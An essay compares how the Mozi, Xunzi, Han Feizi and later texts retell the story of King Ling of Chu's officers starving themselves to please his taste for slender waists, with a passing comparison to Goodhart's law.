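# King Ling of Chu and the slender waists: an ancient Chinese story about pleasing the ruler

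## The king, the story and the texts that tell it

King Ling ruled Chu, a large state in the south of ancient China, from 540 to 529 BCE. In a story that Chinese writers retold for more than a thousand years, he likes slender waists, and the men of his court starve themselves to please him until they cannot stand without leaning on a wall. Philosophers of three schools drew different lessons from the story. In the *Mozi* it serves as evidence that a ruler can change people for the better, in the *Xunzi* as a reason for the ruler to correct himself first, and in the *Han Feizi* as a reason for him to hide what he likes. The story also resembles Goodhart's law, the modern observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and a related problem in AI systems that learn from rewards.

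### The story in the *Mozi*

The *Mozi*, an anthology from the school of the fifth-century thinker Mozi, contains what is probably the oldest surviving version of the story. It appears in one of the chapters on universal love (*jian ai*), the doctrine that people should care for others' states, families and persons as for their own. The Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love II* prints the Chinese beside an English translation by W. P. Mei. In this version, King Ling liked slender waists in his *shi*, the officers and gentlemen who served a ruler, so his ministers limited themselves to one meal a day. They breathed out before tying their belts and could stand up only by holding on to the wall. Within a year, faces at court had turned dark. According to the chapter, the ministers were able to go to these lengths because it pleased their ruler.

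Mei's English loses some of this. It omits the word *shi* from the opening clause, so King Ling likes slender waists in general, while in the Chinese he likes them on the men in his service. It also turns the explanation into a general rule, "what the ruler encourages the ruled will carry out". The Chinese verb means to be pleased with something, which is weaker than encouraging it. In this chapter the officers know King Ling's taste, but he gives no order and offers no reward.

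The anecdote sits between two similar ones. In the first, Lord Wen of Jin liked shabby dress, so his ministers came to court in sheepskin jackets. In the other, King Goujian of Yue liked courage, so he set fire to a boat, announced that the treasures of the state were aboard and beat the drum to signal the advance. More than a hundred of his men died in the flames. In all three stories, a ruler likes something and his men accept hardship to please him. This shared pattern affects how far any one of them can be trusted as history.

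A second chapter, *兼愛下* ("Universal Love III"), which the Chinese Text Project gives with Mei's translation, retells the story with changes. The state is now Jing, another name for Chu. The men who go hungry are again the *shi*, although Mei writes "people". They eat no more than once a day, cannot rise without something firm to hold and cannot walk without a wall for support. This version leaves out the belts, the dark faces and the single year. It adds that the people could be changed within a generation because they wanted to conform to their superior, a refrain the chapter repeats after each of its three anecdotes.

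"Universal Love II" describes how a court changed in a year. "Universal Love III" makes a much larger claim, offering the same diet as proof that a whole people can change in a generation, but in both chapters only the officer class goes without food.

### King Ling's life and death

The *Shiji*, a history that Sima Qian completed around the start of the first century BCE, covers the rulers of Chu in the chapter *楚世家* (Chinese Text Project). The future King Ling first appears there as Prince Wei, a son of King Gong and chief minister to his nephew, the reigning king. In 541 BCE he set out on an embassy to the state of Zheng, but turned back when he heard on the road that his nephew was ill. He went in to ask after the king's health and strangled him, then killed the king's two sons and took the throne.

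King Ling ruled aggressively. He called the lords of the other states to a meeting at Shen and left it looking pleased with himself. He destroyed the state of Chen, and he invited the ruler of Cai to visit, got him drunk and killed him. In one campaign he captured Qing Feng, a nobleman from Qi, and paraded him before the troops as a warning against murdering one's ruler. Qing Feng shouted back that nobody should copy Prince Wei of Chu either, who had murdered his brother's son and taken his place. King Ling had no answer and ordered his death.

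King Ling lost his throne in 529 BCE. He had taken an army to Ganxi to frighten the state of Wu, and he liked the place so much that he would not leave, while his people suffered under forced labour. Three of his younger brothers joined a revolt, and the rebels killed his heir and made one of the brothers king. The army at Ganxi then deserted King Ling after the rebels sent word that men who came home at once would get back their ranks, fields and houses, and that latecomers would be exiled.

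In this account, King Ling wandered alone in the hills, where the country people did not dare to take him in. He met a former palace servant and asked for food, saying that he had not eaten for three days. The servant replied that the new king had threatened death to the family of anyone who helped him, and that there was no food anyway. The king lay down with his head on the man's thigh and fell asleep. The servant slid a clod of earth under the king's head and ran off, and when the king woke he was too weak with hunger to get up. Shen Hai, whose father the king had twice spared, found him and took him home. The king died there that summer.

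So the king who is supposed to have starved his officers until they could not rise unaided ends in the same condition himself. Sima Qian does not remark on the parallel, and his account of the reign never mentions slender waists. The *Zuozhuan*, an older chronicle of the period, also has many stories that discredit the king. Fukuda (2014), in *上博楚簡『霊王遂申』の文献的性格*, a study of a bamboo manuscript about King Ling, draws on it to explain why his accession was unwelcome. Fukuda does not mention waists among the reasons, which are that as a minister Ling had a royal banner made for his own use, attended a meeting of the states dressed almost like a king, and then committed the murder.

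Such an omission is weak evidence, since a historian of wars and successions might leave out a court fashion. It is slightly stronger evidence here because Sima Qian was clearly willing to record things that made this king look bad.

### How old the versions are

Mozi, or Mo Di, was active around 430 BCE, about a century after King Ling's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* describes him as probably an artisan by origin, perhaps a carpenter, and the founder of a disciplined movement that opposed aggressive war and judged policies by their benefit to everyone. In one passage of the *Mozi*, King Hui of Chu, who reigned from 488 to 432 BCE, refuses to receive him because of his low rank. If this account is true, Mozi had some contact with Chu, where the story is set, when older people there could have heard about King Ling from their parents.

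The words "Mozi said" do not show that Mozi told the story himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Texts and Authorship* points out that no part of the *Mozi* is presented as his own writing, and that writers of the time commonly attributed their ideas to a revered teacher.

The two chapters probably come from different writers. Scholars have sorted the core essays of the *Mozi* into groups by their language, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Significance and Chronology of the Triads* argues that these groups mark successive periods. "Universal Love II" falls in a fairly early layer, along with an essay that must date from after 431 BCE because it mentions a war of that year. "Universal Love III" falls in the next layer, along with an essay that was probably written well before 334 BCE, when Chu conquered Yue, because it still counts Yue among the warlike states.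 These dates come from other essays in the same layers, so they date the two chapters only roughly, but they suggest that a later Mohist enlarged the claim from a court changing in a year to a people changing in a generation.

The other two philosophers wrote later still. Xunzi, a Confucian and a critic of the Mohists, was active between about 289 and 238 BCE. Han Fei wrote on how a ruler can keep control of his ministers, and he died in a Qin prison in 233 BCE, almost three hundred years after King Ling's death. Goldin (2013), in *Dao Companion to the Philosophy of Han Fei*, says he was executed on trumped-up charges, while Han Fei's translator Watson says he was sent to Qin as an envoy, imprisoned and driven to suicide. Goldin also distinguishes Han Fei from the *Han Feizi*, the book under his name, because scholars have long doubted that he wrote all of it.

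None of these writers was a witness, and each told the story to win an argument. People told other stories about King Ling too. The manuscript that Fukuda studies tells how, after the fall of Cai in 531 BCE, the king ordered the people of Shen to carry off Cai's valuables and posted inspectors at the gate to make sure nobody left empty-handed. A boy tries three times to leave with nothing, finally accepts a whip and throws it away on the road home. Fukuda reads this as a tale built on historical events that treats its characters with some freedom. The story of the slender waists may well be similar. King Ling could have liked slender waists, and some of his officers could have dieted to please him, but no source outside the literature of persuasion supports the details of the wall and the darkened faces.

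### From hungry officers to palace women

Even the king's name varies between texts. In the *Xunzi* chapter on the way of the ruler, *君道篇第十二*, the whole story is one sentence: King Zhuang of Chu liked slender waists, and so there were hungry people at court. King Zhuang reigned from 613 to 591 BCE and was one of Chu's most successful rulers. The modern edition corrects several words in the surrounding lines but keeps his name. Xunzi may have confused the two kings or known a version about King Zhuang, but his point does not depend on which king of Chu it was.

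The *Han Feizi* also tells the story of King Ling, in the chapter *The Two Handles*, but it describes hunger across the state rather than at court. In English translation, the line reads "his state was full of half-starved people on diets".

Other collections tell the story differently. In the *Strategies of the Warring States*, a body of political anecdotes, a minister reminds a later king of Chu that the *shi* under King Ling ate so little that they needed support to stand. In the *Huainanzi*, a philosophical compendium of the second century BCE, common people cut down their food and starved themselves. In the *Guanzi*, the beautiful women eat less. That book is named after Guan Zhong, a minister who died in 645 BCE, a century before King Ling came to the throne, but an imperial librarian compiled it from older material around 26 BCE. The *History of the Later Han*, from the fifth century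 CE, quotes a first-century letter in which an official cites a saying that many people in the palace starved to death.

| Text | King | Who goes hungry | What happens to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mozi*, "Universal Love II" | Ling of Chu | his ministers | one meal a day; they need a wall to get up; dark faces within a year |
| *Mozi*, "Universal Love III" | Ling of Jing (Chu) | the *shi* | one meal a day; they need support to rise and a wall to walk |
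| *Strategies of the Warring States* | Ling | the *shi* | they eat little and need support to stand |
| *Xunzi* | Zhuang | people at court | they are hungry |
| *Han Feizi* | Ling | people throughout the state | many are half-starved |
| *Huainanzi* | Ling | the common people | they cut their food and starve themselves |
| *Guanzi* | a king of Chu, unnamed | beautiful women | they eat less |
| *History of the Later Han* | a king of Chu, unnamed | people in the palace | many starve to death |

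Nobody dies of hunger in the *Mozi*, where the deaths in "Universal Love II" all occur in the story of the burning boat. The change from starving men to starving women is harder to date because the material in the *Guanzi* is of mixed age, but the saying in the *History of the Later Han* must have encouraged it. A reader who hears that people starved in the palace, and that the king liked slim waists, will think of the women's quarters.

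Poets took the story that way. In "Mengze", named after a marsh in the old territory of Chu, the ninth-century poet Li Shangyin looks at the windblown grass and thinks of all the lovely women whom the king of Chu sent to their graves. He writes that they went without the food of the palace kitchens for nothing, not knowing how much singing and dancing they would ever get to do for the king. The poem is about wasted lives. It leaves out the *shi* and the setting of government service on which the philosophers' arguments depend, so it does not raise their question of how a state is run when ministers starve to suit the ruler.

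Modern retellings often combine the two traditions and add to them. Yang (2023), in *The Bizarre and Dangerous World of Ancient Chinese Weight Loss*, credits the *Mozi* with an account in which concubines, palace maids and officials all diet because the king might otherwise demote, exile or even execute them. Neither the women nor the threats appear in either chapter of the *Mozi*. Yang adds that King Ling built the Zhanghua Palace to house slim-waisted beauties. According to the *Shiji*, he did finish a terrace of that name in the seventh year of his reign, but he filled it with runaways.

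Zhang's *Swallowing pieces of silk, eating cacti or just 1 meal a day* gives a milder version, in which the officials keep to one meal a day for fear of losing the ruler's favour. That is a reasonable guess, but the *Mozi* mentions only the king's pleasure and his men's wish to conform to him. After the anecdotes, "Universal Love III" proposes that rulers promote universal love with rewards and praise and back it with penalties, but in both chapters King Ling's officers become thin without any penalties.

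## Changing what the ruler likes: Mozi, Xunzi and later writers

### Mozi's argument

The people whom Mozi answers in the two chapters on universal love do not dislike the idea. In "Universal Love II", the gentlemen of the day agree that universal love would be excellent, but object that it is too difficult. Mozi's reply has four steps:

1. Eating little, wearing coarse clothes and dying to win a name are things that everyone finds hard.
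2. People have nevertheless done all of them when it pleased their ruler.
3. Universal love is easier, because other people repay it. They love those who love them and benefit those who benefit them, and they return hatred and harm in the same way.
4. People would therefore practise universal love too if it pleased their ruler. They do not practise it now because rulers have not made it their policy and officers have not made it their conduct.

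The anecdotes about the three rulers support the second step. King Ling's officers eat little. Lord Wen of Jin's ministers wear coarse clothes, with sheepskin jackets, simple silk caps, and plain leather belts to hold their swords. In "Universal Love III" they also wear rough cloth and heavy shoes, and go in to see their lord dressed like that. King Goujian's men die in a test of their courage. In the earlier chapter they break ranks to reach the burning boat, and he finally sounds a gong for retreat. In the later one he has spent three years teaching them courage, and he starts the fire because he is not sure that the lessons have worked. Countless men die in the fire and water.

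The three cases are not equally good evidence. Goujian's men were trained soldiers, and they may have been obeying the drum or trying to save the treasure. Lord Wen's ministers did want to please him, but they gave up little more than comfort and fine clothes. King Ling's court fits the argument best, since he gave no order and his officers suffered, though the story may not be true.

Mozi uses the sage kings of antiquity, not these anecdotes, to show that universal love is possible. The gentlemen object separately that it is impossible, like picking up Mount Tai and jumping over a river with it. Mozi answers that nobody has ever done such a thing, whereas the sage kings did practise universal love. Yu dug channels and built dykes to control the floods, for the benefit of peoples in every direction. King Wen stopped powerful men from seizing the farmers' grain and livestock, and under his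 rule orphans and old people without children had someone to depend on.

Universal love differs most from dieting in the third step, repayment. King Ling's officers ruined their health and got only the king's pleasure in return, but someone who treats others well can expect good treatment back. Mozi applies this even to the family, arguing that a son who wants other people to be good to his parents should start by being good to theirs. He quotes an old poem in which someone who receives a peach gives back a plum.

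If universal love benefits those who practise it so much, it is not obvious why they need a ruler to start them off. Mozi thinks the gentlemen do not recognise what is good for them. Another possible reason, which he does not discuss, is that kindness benefits the giver only if others return it, so whoever goes first among selfish neighbours may lose. A ruler could solve that problem by getting everyone to begin together, but he would need an enforceable policy as well as a personal taste for universal love.

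After the anecdotes, "Universal Love III" does propose a policy of praise, rewards and penalties. It predicts that with such encouragement people would turn to universal love as fire rises and water runs downhill. Fraser (2010), in *Doctrinal Developments in MZ 14-16*, points out that both chapters rely on the Mohist theory that people conform to their superiors, but only the later one names the theory, which it also explains more fully. Fraser suggests that the Mohists had by then gained the attention of rulers, who would have wanted more detail. He also thinks the fire and water comparison may be a reply to Confucians who found universal love unnatural.

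The penalties make Mozi's proposal more practical but weaken his argument. King Ling's officers needed no penalties to go hungry, so if universal love is easier than that, people should not need penalties to practise it either.

### Whether people would come to care

All three anecdotes describe outward behaviour that a king can see: keeping a thin waist, wearing a sheepskin jacket and running into a fire. Universal love is an attitude towards other people, and a king cannot see whether someone cares about strangers. A minister could feed the hungry whenever the ruler was watching and feel nothing for them.

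How serious this problem is depends on what the Mohists thought would change "within a generation". The philosophers David Nivison and Bryan Van Norden take the phrase to mean a change in people's motives. On their reading, the Mohists believed either that human nature can be reshaped without limit or that it does not exist. Hui-chieh Loy, who describes this view in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)*, thinks the text allows it but does not require it. To answer the objection that universal love is too difficult, the Mohists need only claim that people as they are would practise it under the right leaders and incentives. Loy points out that a comfort-loving courtier who diets to please his ruler is responding to an incentive, and his motives may not have changed. The soldiers of Yue, conditioned to charge into flames, look more like men whose motives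 have changed.

Loy's reading is more plausible. In the Chinese, the people can be "moved" or "shifted", which could mean a change in their conduct or in their feelings. The explanation that follows is that they wanted to conform to their superior, a motive they had all along. On this reading, the Mohists do not need an extravagant theory of human nature, but their examples are evidence only about behaviour.

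Fraser gives the most favourable version of the Mohists' reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Mohism. He finds three existing motives that would push people towards universal love. People tend to copy leaders they admire, rewards and punishments would make universal love worth their while in the short term, and the general habit of returning good treatment would do so in the long term. He calls the case reasonably persuasive if it covers only the practice of benefiting one another, not the attitude of equal concern, and if that practice is not very demanding.

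The Mohists' own examples suggest that it does not. They mostly involve not harming others, being a good father, son, ruler or subject, helping friends, and looking after people who have no family. Later Mohists said explicitly that people should care equally for everyone but do more for those close to them. Fraser judges that making people care about strangers exactly as much as about themselves would take a "heroic feat of social engineering". The story of King Ling does not show that a ruler's taste could achieve this.

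The Mohists did not, however, think that people act well only for favour or reward. Fraser (2008), in *Mohism and Motivation*, rejects the common view that their psychology was thin and crude, and other parts of the *Mozi* support him. There the Mohists assume that most people want to do what they believe is right and will change their ways when given a better reason. They leave this out of the reply about difficulty, presumably because their opponents would not have accepted it, whereas everyone could see the wish to please the ruler at court.

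"Universal Love III" also argues that people already have a reason to favour universal love. A man is leaving for battle, or on a distant embassy from which he may not return, and must choose someone to look after his parents, wife and children. He can leave them with a friend who cares for others as for himself or with one who does not. Mozi says that nobody is foolish enough to choose the second friend, even someone who rejects universal love in debate. As Loy notes, following Chad Hansen and Van Norden, this shows only that selfish people have reason to want others to be impartial, not that they have reason to become impartial themselves. In a court where the ruler rewarded universal love, a selfish man would do best by pretending to care for others while encouraging everyone else to care sincerely.

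The anecdotes also do not cover what happened once the ruler was gone. Mozi does not say whether the officers of Chu went back to regular meals after 529 BCE. They probably did, given that King Ling's army deserted him at Ganxi as soon as the rebels offered it better terms.

### Xunzi on the ruler's character

Mozi assumes that a ruler could decide to delight in universal love, and concentrates on how the people would respond. Xunzi concentrates on the ruler. His chapter "The Way of the Ruler", which tells the story of King Zhuang of Chu, opens by claiming that some men create order but no laws do. He writes that the methods of the legendary archer Yi survive, but not every generation has a Yi, and that the laws of the sage king Yu survive, but his dynasty no longer rules.

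Xunzi then applies this to the devices officials used to keep dealings honest, such as tallies cut in two so that each party could check the other's half, and a stick for levelling off the grain in a measure. For each device, he names a taste of the ruler's that makes it useless.

| Device | What it is for | What the ruler likes | What officials do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallies and contracts | trust | scheming | they cheat |
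| Drawing lots | impartiality | favouritism | they favour some people over others |
| Scales and weights | fairness | underhand dealing | they deal crookedly |
| Grain measures and levelling stick | uniform amounts | profit | they take too much and give too little |

In the last row, for example, an official might heap the measure when he collects grain and level it when he hands it out, so the people lose grain even though the measure is accurate. Xunzi concludes that such instruments flow from good order and are not its source. The source is the gentleman, by which he means a person of cultivated character. Officials look after the instruments while the gentleman looks after the source, and Xunzi adds that when a spring is muddy, the stream below it is muddy too.

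He gives no actual cases of corruption, only these four parallel statements, but his reasoning up to this point is sound. An accurate device does not make its user honest, and officials who see their ruler enriching himself have less reason to fear him if they do the same. Xunzi then goes further and writes that under a ruler who likes ritual and right conduct, even the common people will be trustworthy without tallies and fair without scales. He says they will also work hard without rewards and obey without punishments, which is the opposite of what "Universal Love III" proposes. His four examples do not support this, because they show only that instruments are not enough. Mismatched tally halves would still expose a clumsy fraud under any king, and the examples leave open whether a good ruler could do without such checks.

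The story of the slender waists comes a little later, when someone asks how to govern a state. Xunzi replies that he has heard of cultivating oneself but never of governing a state. He compares the ruler to the post of a sundial and the people to its shadow, which is straight if the post is straight. He also compares the ruler to a basin and the people to water, which becomes round in a round basin. When the ruler practises archery, he says, the ministers put on thumb rings. He then adds his sentence about King Zhuang's hungry court and repeats his answer about cultivating oneself.

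The comparison with water does not quite fit the story. Water takes the shape of the basin, but nothing suggests that the king himself was thin. His officers were changing themselves to match his taste, and his own build would have made no difference. The story can support Xunzi's advice only if cultivating oneself includes learning to like the right things. The passage on measures suggests that Xunzi means this, since each of the four faults it lists is something the ruler likes.

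Xunzi also says that a ruler who does not love and benefit his people cannot expect them to love him. If they do not love him, they will not work or die for him, and then his army will be weak, his walls will not hold and his enemies will come. King Goujian got men to die by training them and beating a drum, but Xunzi thinks a state needs an attachment that the ruler has to earn. This is a more convincing account of why people stay loyal when a ruler is losing. King Ling had not earned that attachment, and his army at Ganxi deserted him.

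Xunzi considers finding good ministers the ruler's most urgent task. He says the ruler should look for a man committed to the ways of the ancients in an age when no king or duke likes them. Following them makes him poor, but he never stops. This rules out everyone who diets for King Zhuang, because the man Xunzi describes keeps to his course even when it wins him no favour. It is a good test for the first ruler who uses it, but once people know that the king promotes such men, a candidate could put up with a few years of poverty to win a post.

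### Advice to later rulers

Three later texts use the story to address or advise rulers. In the *Strategies of the Warring States*, the minister Mo'ao Zihua brings it up with King Wei, who ruled Chu from 339 to 329 BCE. The king has asked whether Chu ever had ministers who worried about the state without thinking of rank or salary. Zihua tells him about five great ministers of the past. One of them, Meng Gu, rescued the state's law code during an invasion, then turned down the rank and land his king offered and went to live in the hills.

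King Wei sighs that nobody could find such people now. Zihua answers with the example of King Ling's officers, who refused food they wanted and went towards death though they hated it. He adds a version of the saying about archery and thumb rings. He says the only trouble is that King Wei does not like worthy men. If the king truly did, he could have ministers like all five.

Meng Gu poses a difficulty for Zihua's advice, because a king's liking attracts people who want what a king can give, and Meng Gu did not want it. But Zihua does not need Mozi's claim that people will change to suit the ruler. He could be right on a smaller claim that is easier to believe, that capable and honest men already exist in Chu and a king who wanted them would look for them and listen to them.

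Ma Liao, an official of the first century CE, used the story to explain why orders to live frugally fail. The *History of the Later Han* preserves his memorial to his sister, the Empress Dowager Ma. She lived plainly, and he wanted to encourage her. He lists earlier emperors' measures against luxury: Emperor Yuan closed the workshops that made court robes, Emperor Cheng wore washed clothes and Emperor Ai abolished the Music Bureau. Extravagance continued because, Ma writes, people follow what their rulers do and ignore what they say.

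Ma pairs the story of starvation in the palace of Chu with one about a king of Wu whose love of swordsmen left his people covered in scars. He also quotes a rhyme from Chang'an: when people in the capital like high hair, hair in the provinces stands a foot high; when they like broad eyebrows, provincial eyebrows cover half the forehead; and when they like big sleeves, provincial sleeves take a whole bolt of silk. Ma adds that the government's recent rules on luxury soon lapsed. Some officials had failed to enforce them, but he traces the neglect to the capital.

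The rhyme adds a point missing from the *Mozi*, that people far from court exaggerate a fashion as they copy it. Ma's list of emperors, however, does not fit his own explanation very well. Emperor Cheng set a personal example by wearing washed clothes, and this did no more good than closing the workshops. Ma could reply that a single frugal habit in a luxurious palace persuades nobody. If so, a ruler needs to change much more than his clothes, and Ma does not say how much would be enough.

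The *Huainanzi* draws the conclusion least concerned with morality, that power and position are what change customs. Its chapter on the ruler's methods sets the hungry people of Chu beside the people of Yue who risked their lives for a king who liked courage. According to the chapter, the sage Yao could not have reformed a single village by his goodness if he had been a commoner, while people obeyed the tyrant Jie because he was on the throne. This is a problem for Xunzi, because if a bad king's tastes spread as well as a good king's, the story shows how much influence a ruler has but does not by itself give him a reason to be good.

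The *Huainanzi* is not consistent about whether a good man needs a throne to change other people, as Yao supposedly did. In its first chapter, Shun, another sage, is working as a farmer, and within a year his neighbours are competing for the stony fields and offering each other the fertile ones. When he takes up fishing, the fishermen leave the deep pools to one another and keep to the rapids. Shun gives no instructions, and the writer doubts that laws and punishments could have achieved as much. The chapter on the ruler's methods also opens with advice that fits poorly with its use of King Ling. It recommends a ruler who neither loves nor hates things for their beauty or ugliness, so his courtiers would not know what look to starve themselves for. It also says that the kings of old wore strings of beads before their eyes and plugs over their ears.

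## Hiding what the ruler likes: Han Feizi

About a century before the *Huainanzi* advised rulers neither to love nor to hate things, Han Fei gave the same advice, using King Ling's court as one of his examples. It appears in *The Two Handles*, a chapter of the *Han Feizi*, and Han Fei probably wrote most of that book. Xunzi wanted the ruler to learn to like the right things, but Han Fei thought that even a liking for the right things was dangerous once ministers knew about it.

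### Why likes are dangerous

The two handles are punishment (mutilation and death) and reward (honour and wealth). Ministers fear punishment and hope for reward, so a ruler who keeps both in his own hands can control them. Han Fei compares him to a tiger, which can overpower a dog only as long as it keeps its claws and teeth. His example is Tian Chang, a minister in the state of Qi, who asked his duke for titles and stipends and passed them on to other officials. Tian Chang also gave the common people extra grain by using an oversized measure. The duke was no longer the only source of rewards, and in 481 BCE Tian Chang assassinated him.

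Han Fei's explanation is that ministers serve for gain and do not necessarily love their ruler. Goldin (2013), in *Introduction*, points out that another chapter extends this suspicion to the ruler's wife, who may hope for her husband's death because her son will then inherit. Han Fei contrasts private interest with *gong*, which many scholars translate as the public interest, but Goldin argues that it means the ruler's interest. If Goldin is right, Han Fei is advising a king on how to keep his position, which may or may not benefit the people.

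Han Fei begins his argument about likes and dislikes with appointments. If the ruler employs only worthy men, his ministers will use their reputation for worth to put pressure on him. If he appoints people arbitrarily, nothing gets done. So he has to find able men, but as soon as he shows a fondness for worth, everyone at court pretends to have it and he cannot tell the able from the worthless. Han Fei then extends the point to every preference. Once ministers know what a ruler likes and dislikes, they feign the abilities he likes and conceal whatever he would object to. He may then give power to someone who will use it against him.

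Han Fei gives five examples. The first two are the king of Yue's admiration for courage and King Ling's liking for slim waists. The next two come from the court of Duke Huan of Qi, who ruled from 685 to 643 BCE. The duke was jealous and loved the women of his palace, so Shudiao castrated himself to take charge of them. The duke also enjoyed unusual food, so Yiya steamed his own son's head and served it to the duke. Both men used the duke's favour to encroach on his authority. When he died, factions fought over the court, and his body lay unburied until maggots crawled out of the door.

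The last example is Zikuai, king of Yan, who admired worthy men. His minister Zizhi insisted that he would refuse the throne if the king offered it. Watson explains in a note to his translation that the king wanted to imitate the legendary sages who had offered their thrones to the worthy. In 316 BCE Zikuai made the offer, expecting a refusal, and Zizhi accepted. Eno (2010) points out in *Legalism* that the state of Qi then invaded Yan, and Zikuai died in the chaos.

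### Real compliance and pretence

Han Fei's claim about feigning fits Zizhi exactly. The king was looking for a man who did not want the throne, and he took a promise to refuse it as a sign that he had found one. An ambitious man could make that promise as easily as a modest one, since he gave up nothing until the king made the offer.

King Ling's officers, by contrast, feigned very little. They actually became thin, as he wanted. The *Mozi* describes them breathing out before tying their belts, which is the closest they came to a trick, but they were also living on one meal a day. They also gained nothing they could use against him. King Ling lost his throne when his brothers seized it and his army deserted, and no source blames his thin ministers for it.

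Shudiao really had castrated himself, and Yiya's son was dead. The duke could see what the two men had done, but he mistook their ambition for devotion.

The slender waists therefore support a weaker claim than the one Han Fei draws from his list. They show how much people will endure to suit a ruler, and men who will starve for his favour would presumably lie for it too, since lying is easier. The story better fits another line in the *Han Feizi*, from a chapter usually titled "The Way of the Ruler" in English, as Xunzi's chapter is. In Goldin's translation, if the lord's desires are apparent, "the ministers will carve and polish themselves". Carving oneself to suit the ruler is a real change, as a diet is. However, Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, takes the line to mean that the minister embellishes the ruler's desires, which would be closer to flattery.

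The example of Yue is awkward for Han Fei in a different way, because its king gained by showing what he liked. Waleson (2018), in *Self-interest and self-sacrifice in the Han Feizi*, examines fuller versions of the story from elsewhere in the *Han Feizi*. In one, King Goujian is planning to attack the state of Wu and wants men who will make light of death, so he salutes an angry frog for its courage. From the next year on, more than ten men a year offer him their heads. In another, he sets fire to a palace building, and nobody comes to put it out until he announces rewards for fighting the fire and punishment for staying away, when six thousand people rush in. Goujian destroyed Wu in 473 BCE.

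Waleson asks how the *Han Feizi*, which explains human behaviour by self-interest, can account for people who mutilate or kill themselves. His answer, drawn from the book, is that they expected to gain by it, if only in honour after death. This is convincing for Shudiao, who got control of the palace women. It works less well for Yu Rang, a minister who disfigured himself and died trying to avenge his dead lord. Waleson thinks Han Fei saw Yu Rang as chasing fame under the guise of loyalty, but in the passage Han Fei complains only that he won a reputation while doing his lord no good, not that he acted to win it. And if a good name after death counts as self-interest, it is hard to think of a sacrifice that would count against the theory. King Ling's officers are a simpler case, since they wanted the favour of a king who was still alive.

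A ruler might hope to protect himself by looking harder at what such sacrifices reveal about the men who make them. In another chapter of the *Han Feizi*, the dying chief minister Guan Zhong advises Duke Huan to do this. He says that Shudiao cares so little for his own body that he cannot care for his ruler, and he argues in the same way about Yiya and his son. A critic elsewhere in the book rejects this reasoning. By that standard, no ruler would employ a minister who was ready to die for him, and Guan Zhong himself had declined to die for his first master. Besides, if the duke got rid of one Shudiao, another would appear. The critic thinks the duke needed a system of rewards and punishments that would keep such a man from harming him.

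### Names and results

A ruler who hides his feelings still needs a way to decide whom to reward. Han Fei recommends names and results (*xing-ming*), a method he took over from earlier thinkers. A minister makes a proposal, and the ruler gives him a task based on it. When the work is finished, the ruler compares it with the task and the proposal. He rewards the minister if they match and punishes him if they do not.

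Goldin compares this to a modern call for bids. If a bridge needs repair, the ruler waits until someone offers to do the job at a certain cost and by a certain date. He does not look for the minister who seems to know most about bridges, because every schemer who wants the post will seem to know about them. Ambition leads ministers to promise a lot, and fear of punishment stops them from promising more than they can do. The ruler does not have to judge anyone's character, so the method should work as well with a schemer like Shudiao as with an honest man.

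Unlike a modern client, Han Fei's ruler also punishes a minister who achieves more than he promised. Han Fei insists that the ruler doesn't object to great achievements, but thinks the mismatch between promise and result does more harm than the achievement does good. He says little about what the harm is, but suppose a general promises to raise a thousand men and turns up with five thousand. The king has a larger army than he expected, but also a general who can raise an army without telling him. Han Fei does say that when ministers have to keep to their duties and their words, they cannot form cliques and work for one another's benefit.

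He illustrates the rule with a story about Marquis Zhao, who ruled the state of Han in the fourth century BCE. The marquis got drunk and fell asleep, and the keeper of his hat, seeing that he was cold, laid a robe over him. The marquis was pleased when he woke up, and asked his attendants who had done it. He then punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for going beyond his. Han Fei explains that the marquis disliked being cold, but considered it more dangerous for one official to do another's job.

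The hat-keeper had not promised anything, so his offence differed slightly from the general's, but the story shows the rule's drawback. The robe-keeper will presumably be more careful after that day. If he is away, though, a sensible hat-keeper will let the marquis shiver, and in a fire the same caution could kill the marquis. Bryan Van Norden, whose essay Goldin summarises, defends the principle for some offices. He thinks the director of the FBI should do the tasks assigned to the post and refuse all others. But he adds that judges and juries have to apply ideas such as "reasonable doubt", which takes wisdom as well as obedience.

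The story also suggests that hiding one's likes may matter less than Han Fei says. The marquis enjoyed being warm, and his attendants could probably tell. He protected himself by refusing to reward the man who had pleased him.

### Whether a ruler can hide every preference

Ministers can learn something about what the ruler wants from any rule he uses to give rewards. Under the doctrine of "names and results", he wants achievements to match promises, so the safest course is to promise something easy, do it and stop. Punishing ministers for achieving more than they promised makes this worse, since even an able man then has a reason to stop when he reaches his target. Competition would help if a rival offered to do more, but not if the ministers had all agreed to offer little.

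The ruler also reveals his preferences when he chooses between proposals. If he accepts three plans for war and rejects three for canals, his court can tell what he likes without seeing his face. He can also choose only from what ministers propose. Goldin objects that Han Fei's method lets them set the agenda, so problems that offer no minister a profit may never come up. His modern examples are overfishing and global warming.

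Han Fei has a partial answer. In the reply to Guan Zhong, the enlightened ruler openly offers desirable ranks and salaries for service to the state. Everybody knows how to earn a reward, which does no harm as long as only useful work earns one. This position is sensible, but it differs from telling the ruler to do away with likes and dislikes. On this view, King Ling's mistake was having a taste that was no use to Chu, and it mattered much less that his officers knew about it.

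The ruler's personal tastes are hard to hide. Yiya was the duke's cook, and a cook has to know what his master eats. Han Fei even recommends that the ruler sleep alone, in case he reveals his plans by talking in his sleep. In "Wielding Power", the chapter after *The Two Handles*, he tells the ruler to listen in silence as if he were drunk and never be the first to speak. But in "The Difficulties of Persuasion", a chapter for ministers, he teaches them to study the ruler's vanities and play on them, for instance by praising other people who act as the ruler does and never reminding him of his failures. Goldin explains the contradiction by noting that Han Fei is addressing different audiences.

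Even a ruler who hid everything would need to know what his ministers had done. Pines asks who could tell him, apart from ministers and aides with their own reasons to lie. Han Fei recognizes the problem, writing that when a ruler relies on his eyes, his subordinates embellish what he sees, and that when he relies on his ears, they embellish what he hears. His solution is for the ruler to depend on laws and methods instead of his own abilities. But a law against false reports does not show which reports are false, and Pines finds no explanation of where reliable ones would come from. This is the most serious weakness in the remedy, because the ruler cannot compare results with names without reliable reports.

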